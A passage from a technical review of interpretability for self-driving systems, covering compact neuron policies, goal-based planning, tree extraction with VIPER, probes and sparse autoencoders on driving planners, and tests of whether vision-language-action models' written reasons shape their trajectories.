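Lechner and colleagues (2020) kept a neural network but shrank the part that steers to 19 neurons. *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) explains that the wiring of this part imitates the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Signals pass from sensory neurons through two intermediate groups to motor neurons, and most possible connections are absent. Each neuron's activity follows a differential equation, so it depends on the recent past as well as the current image.

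The policy has so few neurons that a researcher can study them one at a time. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) plots one neuron's activity against the car's heading error and distance from the lane centre. The plot shows that the neuron provides finer control when the car is to the right of the centre.

But the 19 neurons only receive features extracted from the camera image by a convolutional network, which scans the image for patterns patch by patch. If that network mistakes a line of fresh tar for a lane marking, the 19 neurons will respond appropriately to a lane that isn't there, and the engineer will have to look for the fault in the opaque part of the system. Inspecting the 19 neurons therefore covers steering well but covers perception poorly, and many faults begin in perception. More recently, researchers in this line have mostly valued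 small networks because they run on cheap hardware. *Neuronal Attention Circuit (NAC) for Representation Learning* (2025) compares several compact designs in a simulated racing game, and all of them chose the right steering action about 80% of the time.

### Planning around other drivers' goals

A planner can also be readable because it reasons openly about what other drivers want. *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2020), by Albrecht and colleagues, describes such a system, IGP2. It assumes that every vehicle is heading for one of a limited set of goals, such as a particular exit from a junction, and gets there using manoeuvres from a fixed list. For each possible goal, the planner works out the best way to reach it and compares this with how the vehicle has actually been driving:

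$$P(g\mid s)\propto P(g)\,e^{-\beta\Delta_g}$$

Here *P(g)* is the probability of goal *g* beforehand, *s* is the observed driving, Δ_g is how much worse that driving is than the best way to reach *g*, and β sets how efficiently the planner expects people to drive. Suppose the car ahead brakes just before a side road. Its driving is 2 units worse than the best way to go straight on, but only 0.2 units worse than the best way to turn off. With β equal to 1 and both goals equally likely beforehand, the terms for going straight and turning are 0.14 and 0.82, which makes the turn about 86% likely.

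The planner then simulates many sequences of its own manoeuvres against these predictions and picks the one with the best outcome. Engineers can check which goals it considered, the probability it assigned to each and how the rejected manoeuvres scored. *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (2022) builds on this to explain the planner's choices in sentences. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022), IGP2 drove efficiently in a range of simulated urban scenes, and the same group has since developed both a version that accounts for hidden objects and another goal recogniser made of readable trees.

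The weak point is the list of goals, which may be incomplete. If it doesn't include stopping in the road to let out a passenger, the planner will divide its probabilities among the wrong goals when a driver does this. An engineer who investigates can at least see that the right goal was missing and add it.

### Copying a network into a tree

Instead of training a readable policy from scratch, developers can train an opaque one and then fit a surrogate model to it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, do this with a method called VIPER. The obvious approach would be to record the network's decisions and fit a tree to them. But the tree will make small mistakes, drift into situations that the network would have avoided, and have no examples of what to do there. VIPER therefore works in a loop:

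1. The network controls the system, while a program records each situation and the action chosen.
2. The program trains a tree on these records.
3. The tree takes control, and the program records what the network would have done in each situation the tree gets into.
4. The program adds these records to the old ones, trains a new tree and returns to step 3. At the end, it keeps the best tree.

Some situations matter more than others, so before training each tree the program picks records at random with weights

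$$\text{weight}(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where *V(s)* is the total future score the network expects from situation *s*, and *Q(s,a)* is what it expects if it first takes action *a*. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible mistake. On an empty motorway, the network might expect 100 points, or 99 after the worst action, for a weight of 1. Behind a stopped lorry, it might expect 95 points, or 5 after the worst action, for a weight of 90, so the tree sees that record 90 times as often. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves) for a perfect score, and the same loop without the weights needed 7,967.

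Developers often judge a surrogate by how often it agrees with the original policy, which can be badly misleading because the rate doesn't show how serious the disagreements are. A car that makes 10 decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a surrogate that agrees 98% of the time disagrees on 720 of them, a total of 72 seconds. Those disagreements don't matter if they are slight differences in speed on an empty road, but if 20 come in a row as a pedestrian steps out, the surrogate does the wrong thing for two seconds, in which a car at 15 metres per second travels 30 metres.

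Bastani and colleagues prove that a copy can match the best policy's choices more often than another copy does and still perform worse. In their example, the best policy goes left along a row of positions and turns off at the right moment to earn, say, 300 points. A copy that always goes left differs from it at only one position, but misses the turning and earns nothing. Another copy always goes right and differs almost everywhere, yet it reaches a different reward and earns 299.5 points.

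A tree also allows proofs that are usually infeasible for a network. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree of 31 nodes for a simplified version of Pong, then looked for any way the tree could lose using a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. It found one where the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. They added a test for this case at the top of the tree, ran the solver again, and proved in under 5 seconds that the corrected tree never loses.

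However, the network they had copied the tree from did not have this fault. That doesn't matter if the tree replaces the network, because the proof then applies to the policy in use. But if the network goes on driving and the tree only explains it, engineers may repair faults that the network doesn't have and miss the ones it does. The proof also relied on equations for how the ball moves. Bastani and colleagues had no such equations for the original Atari game, so they could not attempt the proof there, and nobody has them for pedestrians.

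The other problem is that the trees can be too large to read. To control a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree of 9,757 nodes, which scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189. At ten seconds per node, reading it would take 27 hours. An engineer could trace one decision through perhaps a dozen tests, and a computer could check the whole tree, but it is too large to give a person a readable account of the whole policy. Better algorithms may help a little, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not strike the best balance between size and performance. Some behaviour doesn't fit a tree, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the extracted trees then perform poorly. Performance also varied in Paleja and colleagues' tests, where a tree copied from the largest network using a similar loop did slightly better than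 the network on the figure-of-eight road (1,114 against 1,104) but much worse at keeping in lane (395 against 478).

### Rules and programs written by language models

Hand-written rules fell out of favour partly because experts take so long to write them. Language models can now write them in minutes. *ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among three roles, all filled by a language model. The first describes driving tactics in words, the second turns them into a decision tree in Python, and the third uses crash reports from a simulator to identify whether the tactics or the code were at fault, after which the cycle repeats. The finished tree drives the car without a language model and takes less than a millionth of a second per decision. DiLu, a system in which a language model makes each decision, takes 12 to 14 seconds.

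On simulated motorways, Zeng and colleagues' trees drove for an average of 25 seconds without a crash in normal traffic and 14 seconds in very dense traffic. DiLu averaged 23 and 10 seconds, and a reinforcement-learning network with rather little training averaged 11 and 6. These times are short for every method, partly because the simulator allowed no speed below 20 metres per second. The trees are small, but they become harder to follow as traffic gets denser. In a separate experiment, the tree for the busiest setting had 65 nodes and a depth of 34, so a single decision could depend on 34 tests in a row.

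Other systems use the same idea differently. In *COvolve* (2026), a language model improves a Python policy for the CARLA simulator one structural change at a time, which should make each change's effect easier to judge. *FixDrive* (2025) describes a less demanding use, in which the model repairs unwanted behaviour by writing short rules, each with a trigger, conditions (for example, that an obstacle is within 20 metres) and an action. Outside driving, evolved programs in *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) earned lower average rewards than neural networks but were more reliable on measures of safety.

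The most ambitious version leaves an opaque model unchanged and improves the code around it. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a driving model with written skills for tasks such as merging and passing obstacles. Coding agents read the records of past drives and revise the skills. On routes the agents had never used for revisions, one model's driving score rose from 25 to 52. An engineer can read each revision, but the steering often still comes from the opaque model.

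### Does readability cost performance?

Rudin's position implies that the driving policy needn't be opaque. A fair test has to give the readable and the opaque planner the same information. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) does this with UniAD, the network with readable stages. Look kept UniAD's perception and replaced only its planner, trying 16 textbook planners in its place. The best of these first searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles, then adjusts steering and speed to minimise a written cost function, checking the car's position at each moment against the forecast positions of other vehicles.

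In a photorealistic closed-loop simulator, that planner scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's own planner. It hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's. Nine of the 16 textbook planners beat the learned one and seven did worse, so readability alone did not ensure good driving. When other cars steered straight at the test car, the best textbook planner had no advantage, because the forecasts it relied on were wrong. A learned model from 2026 scored higher than the best textbook planner on the same scenarios, with 44.9.

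Results are similar when planners receive perfect information about the road and other vehicles. These scores, collected by Look, come from nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark based on recorded traffic:

| Planner | Type | Ordinary scenes | Hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Look's best on this benchmark | Rules | 90.4 | 79.3 |
| CaRL | Learned | 90.6 | – |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.8 | 69.2 |
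| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned, with rules | 92.9 | 82.0 |

*RAD-LAD* (2026) likewise reports that many learned planners struggle to match PDM-Closed in closed-loop tests. *Mosaic* (2026) reports that adding rules to a learned planner raises its score substantially. But the benchmark may overstate how well rule-based planners drive, because its simulated drivers also follow a simple formula. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with more realistic ones, the scores of rule-based planners fell.

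ROSE-Drive provides the clearest evidence that replacing learned components with readable ones can make driving worse. Huang and colleagues' full system successfully completed 60 of 62 routes. When they used decision trees instead of a language model to select tasks, it completed 50. When they kept the language model but replaced the learned driving model with a rule-based planner, it completed 27, fewer than the 39 the driving model completed alone. They ran each version only once and chose 18 of the routes because the driving model did badly on them, but a drop from 60 to 27 is too large to attribute to chance.

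The two experiments replaced different learned planners, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Look's. UniAD dates from 2023, while the driving model in ROSE-Drive is from 2026 and considerably more capable. Look warns that stronger learned planners may be harder to beat. The rule-based planners also differed. On present evidence, replacing a mediocre learned planner with a readable one reduces driving performance little or not at all if the scene description is good, but replacing a strong one can reduce it a great deal. Neither experiment measures how readable perception would affect performance, because both used neural networks for perception.

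A readable planner can help diagnose crashes even if it never drives a car. UniAD's planner hit another car in 182 of Look's runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look could attribute those crashes to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so the fault could lie in the perception or the learned planner.

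## Can the features inside a driving network be identified?

Replacing a strong opaque planner with a readable one can make a car drive much worse, so engineers also have reason to study the opaque network itself. Researchers look inside it for *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something in the scene or in the car's behaviour, such as a red light or a slow left turn. Unlike a surrogate model, a feature is part of the network that drives the car. It helps with analysis only if researchers can work out what it responds to and show that it affects the driving.

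### Looking for something specific

The simplest method starts with a quantity that people can already measure, such as the speed of the car in front. Researchers run the trained network on recorded scenes, save the activity of one layer and fit a weighted sum of its numbers, called a linear probe, to predict the speed. If the probe predicts the speed well in new scenes, the layer contains that information. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio (2016). *Words in Motion* (2024) applies it to networks that forecast how road users will move, and *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses it to test whether vision-language models for driving contain accessible information about speed.

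*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used probes to study collisions. One driving policy was trained to imitate people and another by reinforcement learning, both on vehicle positions rather than camera images. The probes predicted which square of an 8 × 8 grid another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Four, three and two seconds before a collision, the signal for the vehicle that the imitating policy was about to hit was weak and spread out. It became clear only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. The reinforcement-learning policy showed the same pattern, though it crashed much less often. These results suggest that late prediction is the fault, but the evidence is coarse because each square is 12.5 metres wide and can contain several lanes.

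A probe shows that a layer contains some information, but the rest of the network may not use it. To test this, Jeon and colleagues changed the activity of an early layer so that the probe placed another vehicle in a different square. They then ran the rest of the network and used a second probe to read its plan for its own car. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitating policy, 37 of 58 for the other policy, and 40 of 64 for SMART, an existing model that forecasts several vehicles' paths. So the networks use these predictions at least some of the time. However, the second probe only estimates the plan, and the experiment didn't show whether the car would have avoided a crash.

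### Why one neuron responds to several unrelated things

A probe can detect only features that someone has thought to look for. If a network brakes for mailboxes and nobody suspects it, nobody will train a probe to detect mailboxes. An engineer would prefer a list of everything the network has learned.

A single neuron, the unit that computes one number in a layer, often responds to several unrelated things, so listing a network's neurons doesn't reliably identify its features. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) gives the usual explanation, that networks often learn more features than a layer has neurons. The features then have to share neurons, which researchers call superposition.

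Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network has learned three features:

| Feature | Activity of neuron A | Activity of neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | 1 | 0 |
| Car ahead | 0 | 1 |
| Wet road | 0.6 | 0.8 |

An engineer who has looked only at recordings from dry days might name neuron A "red light". But on the first wet day, neuron A is also active at every green light. Features can share neurons in this way as long as few features are present at once, because each feature still produces its own combination of activity.

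### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activity as a few active features out of many. Researchers train it on activity recorded from the driving network, which stays the same. If *x* is the layer's activity, the autoencoder computes

$$z=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x,\;k)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

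The encoder weights *W*_enc turn the activity *x* into one value per feature. TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative values to zero. From the result, *z*, the decoder weights *W*_dec produce an approximation *x̂* of the original activity. Training adjusts both sets of weights to reduce the reconstruction loss, which is the squared difference between *x* and *x̂*.

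In this example, the two neurons above have activity (1.0, 1.5), and *k* is 1. For simplicity, the encoder and decoder both use the patterns in the table as their weights.

1. Encoding gives 1.0 for the red light, 1.5 for the car ahead, and 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.8 for the wet road.
2. Only the largest value, 1.8 for the wet road, remains.
3. Decoding multiplies the wet-road pattern by 1.8, which gives (1.08, 1.44).
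4. The loss is 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.01.

So the autoencoder attributes the activity to a wet road. But a red light of strength 1.0 together with a car ahead of strength 1.5 would have produced exactly the same activity. The autoencoder could not produce this explanation because it could use only one feature. Its answer depends on the assumption that few features are active, and on the researchers' choice of *k* and the number of features.

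The autoencoder also numbers its features without naming them, so people look at the scenes that activate each feature most and try to see what those scenes have in common. This work may be unnecessary when an engineer already knows what to look for. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simple linear methods at detecting known quantities. The main attraction of sparse autoencoders is that they might reveal something unexpected.

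### The features of a single-camera planner

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues apply the method to their own planner. The planner receives an image from one front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and a route instruction (left, right or straight on). It combines these into a list of 384 numbers, generates 50 candidate trajectories from the list, and picks the one it predicts will have the lowest displacement error. Trained on 250,000 samples from Waymo's recordings, the planner had an average error of 1.40 metres over five seconds, slightly lower than the 1.48 to 1.50 metres of three similar planners.

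Their autoencoder rewrote the 384 numbers as 384 features, with at most 24 active at a time. The researchers grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes and found four groups. The scenes that most activated these groups showed, respectively, slow driving straight on, fast driving straight on, slow left turns and slow right turns. When they assigned each of 106,360 scenes to its most active group, the group matched the route instruction 98.3% of the time.

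That figure is less impressive than it seems, because the route instruction is one of the planner's inputs, so the autoencoder recovered something the researchers had put in. The speed that separates the two straight-on groups is also an input. Most scenes also had the same instruction. The match rates were 99.8% for straight on, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right, which implies that between 78% and 89% of all scenes were straight on, and always answering "straight on" would have been right that often.

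A second experiment measured how much the features depend on each input. Gagvani and colleagues combined 9,000 images with all three instructions and two past motions (standing still and driving at about 6 metres per second), and ran the planner on all 54,000 combinations. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, the instruction for 26.1% and past motion for 24.0%. Another 18.5% came from interactions between the image and the other inputs. About two thirds of the variation therefore did not depend on the camera image, so the planner could be relying heavily on the shortcut of extending the car's past motion. However, turns were much more common in this experiment than in the recordings, so the camera may matter more in ordinary driving.

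The researchers edited the camera images and kept the other inputs fixed to find features that respond to particular objects. In one scene, turning a green light red strongly changed a few features, and the planned path changed from crossing the junction to stopping. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path. Some edits had little effect on the plan, including one that added a clearly visible stop sign.

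The researchers then tested whether such features cause braking by amplifying them one at a time and running the rest of the planner. (They call this "steering", in a sense unrelated to the steering wheel.) If a feature becomes more active when a light turns red, amplifying it should make the car brake harder. For the features that responded most to red lights, stop signs and added pedestrians, amplification changed braking in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, which is weak, although Gagvani and colleagues call it moderate. The response explains about 3% of the variation in the effect.

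Some features have a consistent effect. Amplifying feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes tested. But this feature belongs to the group for driving fast and straight, so an engineer relying on the group's label would be unlikely to expect it to increase braking. Labels based on what usually happens when a feature is active can also mislead. These labels correctly predicted the direction of the effect on the path's curvature for only 40% of features, which is worse than guessing.

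The researchers also used the features to improve the planner. They trained a small add-on network (an adapter) to correct the error the planner predicted for each of the 50 candidates, so that it would pick a better one. With the features as input, the adapter reduced displacement error by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres. With the original 384 numbers as input, it achieved 80% of that improvement, so most of the benefit came from adding an adapter and about 1 centimetre came from the sparse features.

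### Linking features to a driving score

Motzkus and Bernhard studied two existing planners, GTRS and iPad, for the Safe AI Engineering project. Both planners score many candidate paths and choose the best. The score comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recorded drives. To calculate the score, the results of rule checks, such as whether the car stays on the road and avoids at-fault collisions, are multiplied by a weighted average of other measures, such as progress along the route and the safety margin before a possible collision.

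Suppose one path passes every check, so each check counts as 1, and gets 0.5 for progress and 1 for its safety margin. With equal weights, it scores 0.75. A faster path gets 0.9 for progress but leaves the road, so one of its checks is 0 and its whole score is 0. A planner can therefore gain a lot by giving up some progress to avoid violations.

iPad predicts only the overall score, while GTRS has a separate scoring head for each part of it, so an engineer can ask which features affect the traffic-light score and which affect the collision score. Motzkus and Bernhard inserted an autoencoder with 256 features, 64 of them active at a time, just before these heads. They avoided a larger one partly because NAVSIM contains many moments from the same drives, and extra features might have memorised particular drives.

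Motzkus and Bernhard first looked for what each feature responds to in the image. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, but set the relevance of every feature except one to zero before passing the remaining relevance back to the pixels. In one scene, a feature that responds to yellow road markings at left turns was very active, but its relevance was negative because the chosen path went straight on. An engineer can therefore distinguish what the network detected from what counted in favour of the chosen path. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that the resulting heatmaps can mislead, for instance when a feature responds to lighting or weather, which has no particular place in the image.

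To link features to heads, they replaced each feature's value with its average over the dataset and measured how much each head's output changed. Researchers call this patching. The influence of feature *i* on head *h* is

$$I_{h,i}=\text{average of }\big|f_h(z)-f_h\big(z^{(i\leftarrow \bar z_i)}\big)\big|$$

where *f_h* is the head's output and *z̄ᵢ* is the feature's average value. If the traffic-light head outputs 0.95 in a scene and 0.80 after the replacement, the feature's influence in that scene is 0.15. Testing every feature like this would take too long, so Motzkus and Bernhard used gradients to pick out the most promising ones first.

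One of the links may be a fault. Feature 58 responds to a car close ahead, yet it influences the traffic-light head. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the network has learned a correlation, since a car close ahead often means a queue at a junction. If they are right, the network may judge a red light less reliably when no other car is waiting. An engineer could test this with recordings of red lights on empty roads, which makes the explanation more usable than many heatmaps.

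They also found that removing the rear camera from iPad's input did not change the activity of its features at all. This matters because a driver changing lanes needs to see what is coming from behind. However, an engineer could have found this without an autoencoder, by comparing the planned paths with and without the camera.

A drawback of the separate heads is that the traffic-light head gives its highest score when the scene has no traffic light, because it scores the absence of a violation. The highest-scoring scenes therefore show very little about how the head recognises a red light. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that designers should train heads to detect violations and convert the result into a score afterwards.

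### Removing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to repair GTRS without retraining it. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero in every scene and measured the results on NAVSIM's evaluation data:

| | With the autoencoder | After removing three features |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
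| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original planner, without the autoencoder, scored 0.524. Inserting the autoencoder lowered the score, but removing the three features then raised it above the original. The car became more cautious, making about a sixth less progress but staying on the road more often.

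This is the most striking result in the field so far, but it doesn't show that the engineers understood the fault. Motzkus and Bernhard do not say what the three features respond to. They identified the features by their influence on the heads, which would have been possible even if the features meant nothing to a person. They also don't compare removing these features with removing three others.

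They also don't say which recordings they used to choose the features. If they used the evaluation data, some of the gain may come from picking features that happened to suit those scenes, and the repair might help less on others. Testing the repair on recordings that weren't used to choose the features would settle this.

The comparison of different autoencoders gives another reason for caution. Eight of the designs reproduced at least 98% of the variation in the layer's activity. With these autoencoders in place and no features removed, GTRS scored between 0.418 and 0.552. One of them therefore beat the original planner just through small errors in reproducing its activity. The score of 0.593 is higher than any of these, so removing the features probably did help, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement over the original planner came from this.

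Setting a feature to zero everywhere is also an imprecise fix. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that holding internal values constant often makes vision-language-action models worse at their tasks, because the edit doesn't adapt as the situation changes. A feature that leads GTRS off the road in one scene might help it steer around an obstacle in another.

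### Features made of several numbers

An ordinary sparse autoencoder represents each feature with a single number, which may be too simple for something like a car, which looks different from behind and from the side. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested *blocks*, features made of up to four numbers that are active or inactive together. The size of a block's activity can show how strongly the network responds to a car, and the mix of its numbers can vary with the kind of view. Their own version also lets a block contribute to neighbouring parts of the image, which suits large objects such as roads.

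They studied three driving world models, which are networks that combine predicting how a scene will develop with choosing the car's actions. For each feature or block, they compared the part of the image where it was active with the labelled position of an object. A perfect overlap scores 1. They also tested whether a probe could tell red lights from green ones using all the features together, where guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the results for an early, a middle and a late layer of two of the models, averaged over several kinds of autoencoder:

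| | Single-number features | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| DriveWAM, roads | 0.55 / 0.49 / 0.35 | 0.75 / 0.70 / 0.63 |
| DriveWAM, cars | 0.26 / 0.29 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.40 / 0.30 |
| DriveWAM, red or green | 0.54 / 0.80 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.58 / 0.62 |
| SimWAM, roads | 0.37 / 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.63 / 0.62 / 0.58 |
| SimWAM, cars | 0.25 / 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.38 / 0.39 / 0.32 |
| SimWAM, red or green | 0.61 / 0.80 / 0.52 | 0.65 / 0.73 / 0.61 |

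Blocks located roads and cars better than single-number features did in every layer. This may be partly because both methods could use 64 features at each position in the image, but 64 blocks contain up to 256 numbers. For traffic lights, blocks did better in two layers but worse in the middle one, which matters most here because single-number features did best there. But the test included only 17 lights, five of them red, so misreading one red light could lower a score by about 0.1.

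Locating a traffic light in the image was harder still. In a version that Tao and colleagues trained on 800 scenes, the best block at this scored about 0.05. Much of the difficulty comes from the coarse grid on which the models process images. DriveWAM's grid has 8 rows and 14 columns, so a traffic light fills only a small part of one cell. An engineer investigating a missed red light would still get little help from a feature that can't show where the light is.

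Tao and colleagues also selected 16 cases in which a model's plan led to a simulated collision, and searched in each case for a change to one or two blocks that would avoid it. They found one in 15 cases. When they repeated the runs twice with different random noise, 11 of these changes avoided an at-fault collision every time, and six of the 11 also passed every other driving check, such as comfort and staying on the road.

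In one case, SimWAM was about to hit a box truck. Adding a particular pattern within a block associated with cars delayed the vehicle by about half a second, and it no longer hit the truck. Three random patterns within the same block did not prevent the collision, so the choice of pattern mattered. Most of the experiments above had weaker controls.

However, the change was about ten times as large as the layer's entire original activity. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found a similar problem in two language models. The edits that worked were 26 and 77 times as large as the changes that normally occur, and edits of a natural size had little effect. A network pushed this far from its normal activity may brake for reasons that play no part in its normal driving. The crash experiment shows that certain blocks can prevent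 a collision, but not that those blocks caused it.

### How much of the network do the features explain?

Much of each network remains unexplained. In the single-camera planner, the four groups contain 161 of the 384 features, and 44 features were not active in any of the 106,360 scenes. Motzkus and Bernhard say that giving every feature a clear meaning is generally not feasible. Their autoencoder and that of Gagvani and colleagues each describe one late stage of the planner, after it has processed the camera image. If the network loses information about a pedestrian before that stage, an engineer may see only that no feature for pedestrians became active.

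Researchers usually report how much of a layer's activity an autoencoder can rebuild, but this is a poor measure of coverage. Tao and colleagues rebuilt only about 75% of the variation even in their best blocks. Motzkus and Bernhard's autoencoder rebuilt 99.5%, but the driving score still fell from 0.524 to 0.496, evidently because the missing 0.5% included something the planner used.

None of the three autoencoder studies let an edited network drive in a closed loop. Gagvani and colleagues compared trajectories with recorded ones, and the other road users in NAVSIM don't react to the car. In the crash experiments, the model made a single four-second plan and never revised it. A car that slows down to avoid a lorry might therefore pass the test even if the driver behind would have hit it on a real road.

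For now, an engineer who removes or amplifies a feature can't judge the effect from the feature's name and has to test the whole car again, much as after retraining. The method is more useful for deciding what to test. For example, the engineer can collect specific recordings to test the link between a car ahead and the traffic-light score, and can check the result without trusting the autoencoder.

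## Do the reasons a driving model writes explain its actions?

A sparse autoencoder produces numbered features that people have to interpret. A vision-language-action model seems to make this step unnecessary, because it writes a reason in plain English each time it plans a trajectory. For example, one of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models might write that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking.

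The model's written reasons come with every plan, and any engineer can read them. Their value for analysis therefore depends mostly on whether they faithfully reflect how the model chose the plan, since an engineer who relies on an unfaithful reason can end up looking for the wrong fault.

### From images to text to trajectory

A language model represents words or parts of words, called tokens, as lists of numbers. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A vision-language-action model also turns camera images and the car's recent motion into tokens, so it can continue the sequence with a sentence about the scene.

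NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a fixed order of images, motion, reason and trajectory, in which each item can depend on everything before it. This order allows the trajectory to depend on the reason but doesn't require it, because the model can plan the trajectory from the images without using the reason.

Models also differ in how they get from the text to a path. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents a single network that writes its reasoning and then continues with tokens that stand for short movements of the car. *ORION* (2025) describes a language model connected to a separate planner by one "planning token". According to *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026), this token is a list of 4,096 numbers, which the planner turns into candidate paths covering three seconds. The Alpamayo models also have a separate planner, which starts from random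 noise and refines it step by step into a path. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* lists about 8 billion parameters for the language part of Alpamayo 1.5 and about 2 billion for its planner.

| Model | What it writes | How the text can affect the path |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Several steps of reasoning | The same network reads it while writing the movement tokens |
| ORION | Answers to questions about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision | Only through the planning token |
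| Alpamayo-R1 | One sentence with a decision and its cause | The planner uses the network's internal data about both the images and the text |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | The same | The same, after extra training meant to make text and path agree |

Writing a reason may improve a model's driving even if the reason is not faithful. *Alpamayo-R1* reports up to 12% better planning accuracy in difficult cases than a version that outputs only trajectories. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which only has to improve the action.

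### Changing the text and measuring the path

Researchers usually grade a model's text against reference answers and its path against a human driver's. Across ten driving models, *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found no correlation between how well a model answered questions about causes and how accurately it planned. Even high scores on both would not show that the path depended on the text. Testing that requires changing the text while keeping everything else the same.

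Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with all four models in the table. They let each model write its text, edited the text in one of five ways, and had the model plan again from the edited text and the same images.

| Edit | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Removes the text | An empty space |
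| Filler | Substitutes meaningless tokens of the same length | Rows of full stops |
| Swap | Inserts a decision from another scene | Slowing for speed bumps becomes accelerating to keep up with a vehicle |
| Mistake | Has a language model rewrite the decision | Nudging left around a truck on the right becomes nudging right around a truck on the left |
| Negate | Reverses the decision with a fixed template | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the way is clear |

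A model might react to any change of wording, including one that leaves the meaning alone. So Manalu and colleagues also had each text paraphrased, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase in the same scene:

$$\Delta_T(s)=D\big(a_T(s),\,a_{\text{self}}(s)\big)-D\big(a_{\text{paraphrase}}(s),\,a_{\text{self}}(s)\big)$$

Here *a_self* is the path the model plans in scene *s* from its own text, *a_T* is the path it plans after edit *T*, and *D* is the displacement error between two paths. If negating the decision moves the path by 0.9 metres on average and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 metres.

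To judge whether 0.6 metres is a lot, Manalu and colleagues blanked out the cameras and measured how far the same model's path moved. If it moved 3 metres, the edit had 20% of the effect of blanking the cameras. The table gives the results as such percentages, calculated from the distances they report for 799 scenes from one dataset (DriveLM) and 349 from another (PhysicalAI-AV, which is in the Alpamayo models' usual format).

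| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to text with a changed meaning. Editing ORION's text to call for the opposite of its decision moved its path no further than a paraphrase did. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded to all three changes of meaning, with effects 14% to 19% as large as the effect of blanking the camera. Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly to one of them.

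Manalu and colleagues conclude that the text is only weakly connected to the driving. That is hard to dispute for AutoVLA and ORION. For Alpamayo 1.5, the conclusion depends on comparing the effect of editing a sentence with the effect of removing the cameras, which is a severe standard. A model with no cameras loses the road, the traffic and the signals all at once, whereas an edited sentence changes one decision. If the new decision is to pass a truck on the other side, a path that follows it perfectly may move by only a metre or two. It would be fairer to compare the path's movement with the distance that the new sentence calls for. Displacement error can't provide that comparison because it doesn't show whether the path moved in the direction of the new decision.

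The edited sentences also contradict what the cameras show. A planner might partly disregard a false sentence but still rely on true ones, so these percentages may understate how much the original text mattered.

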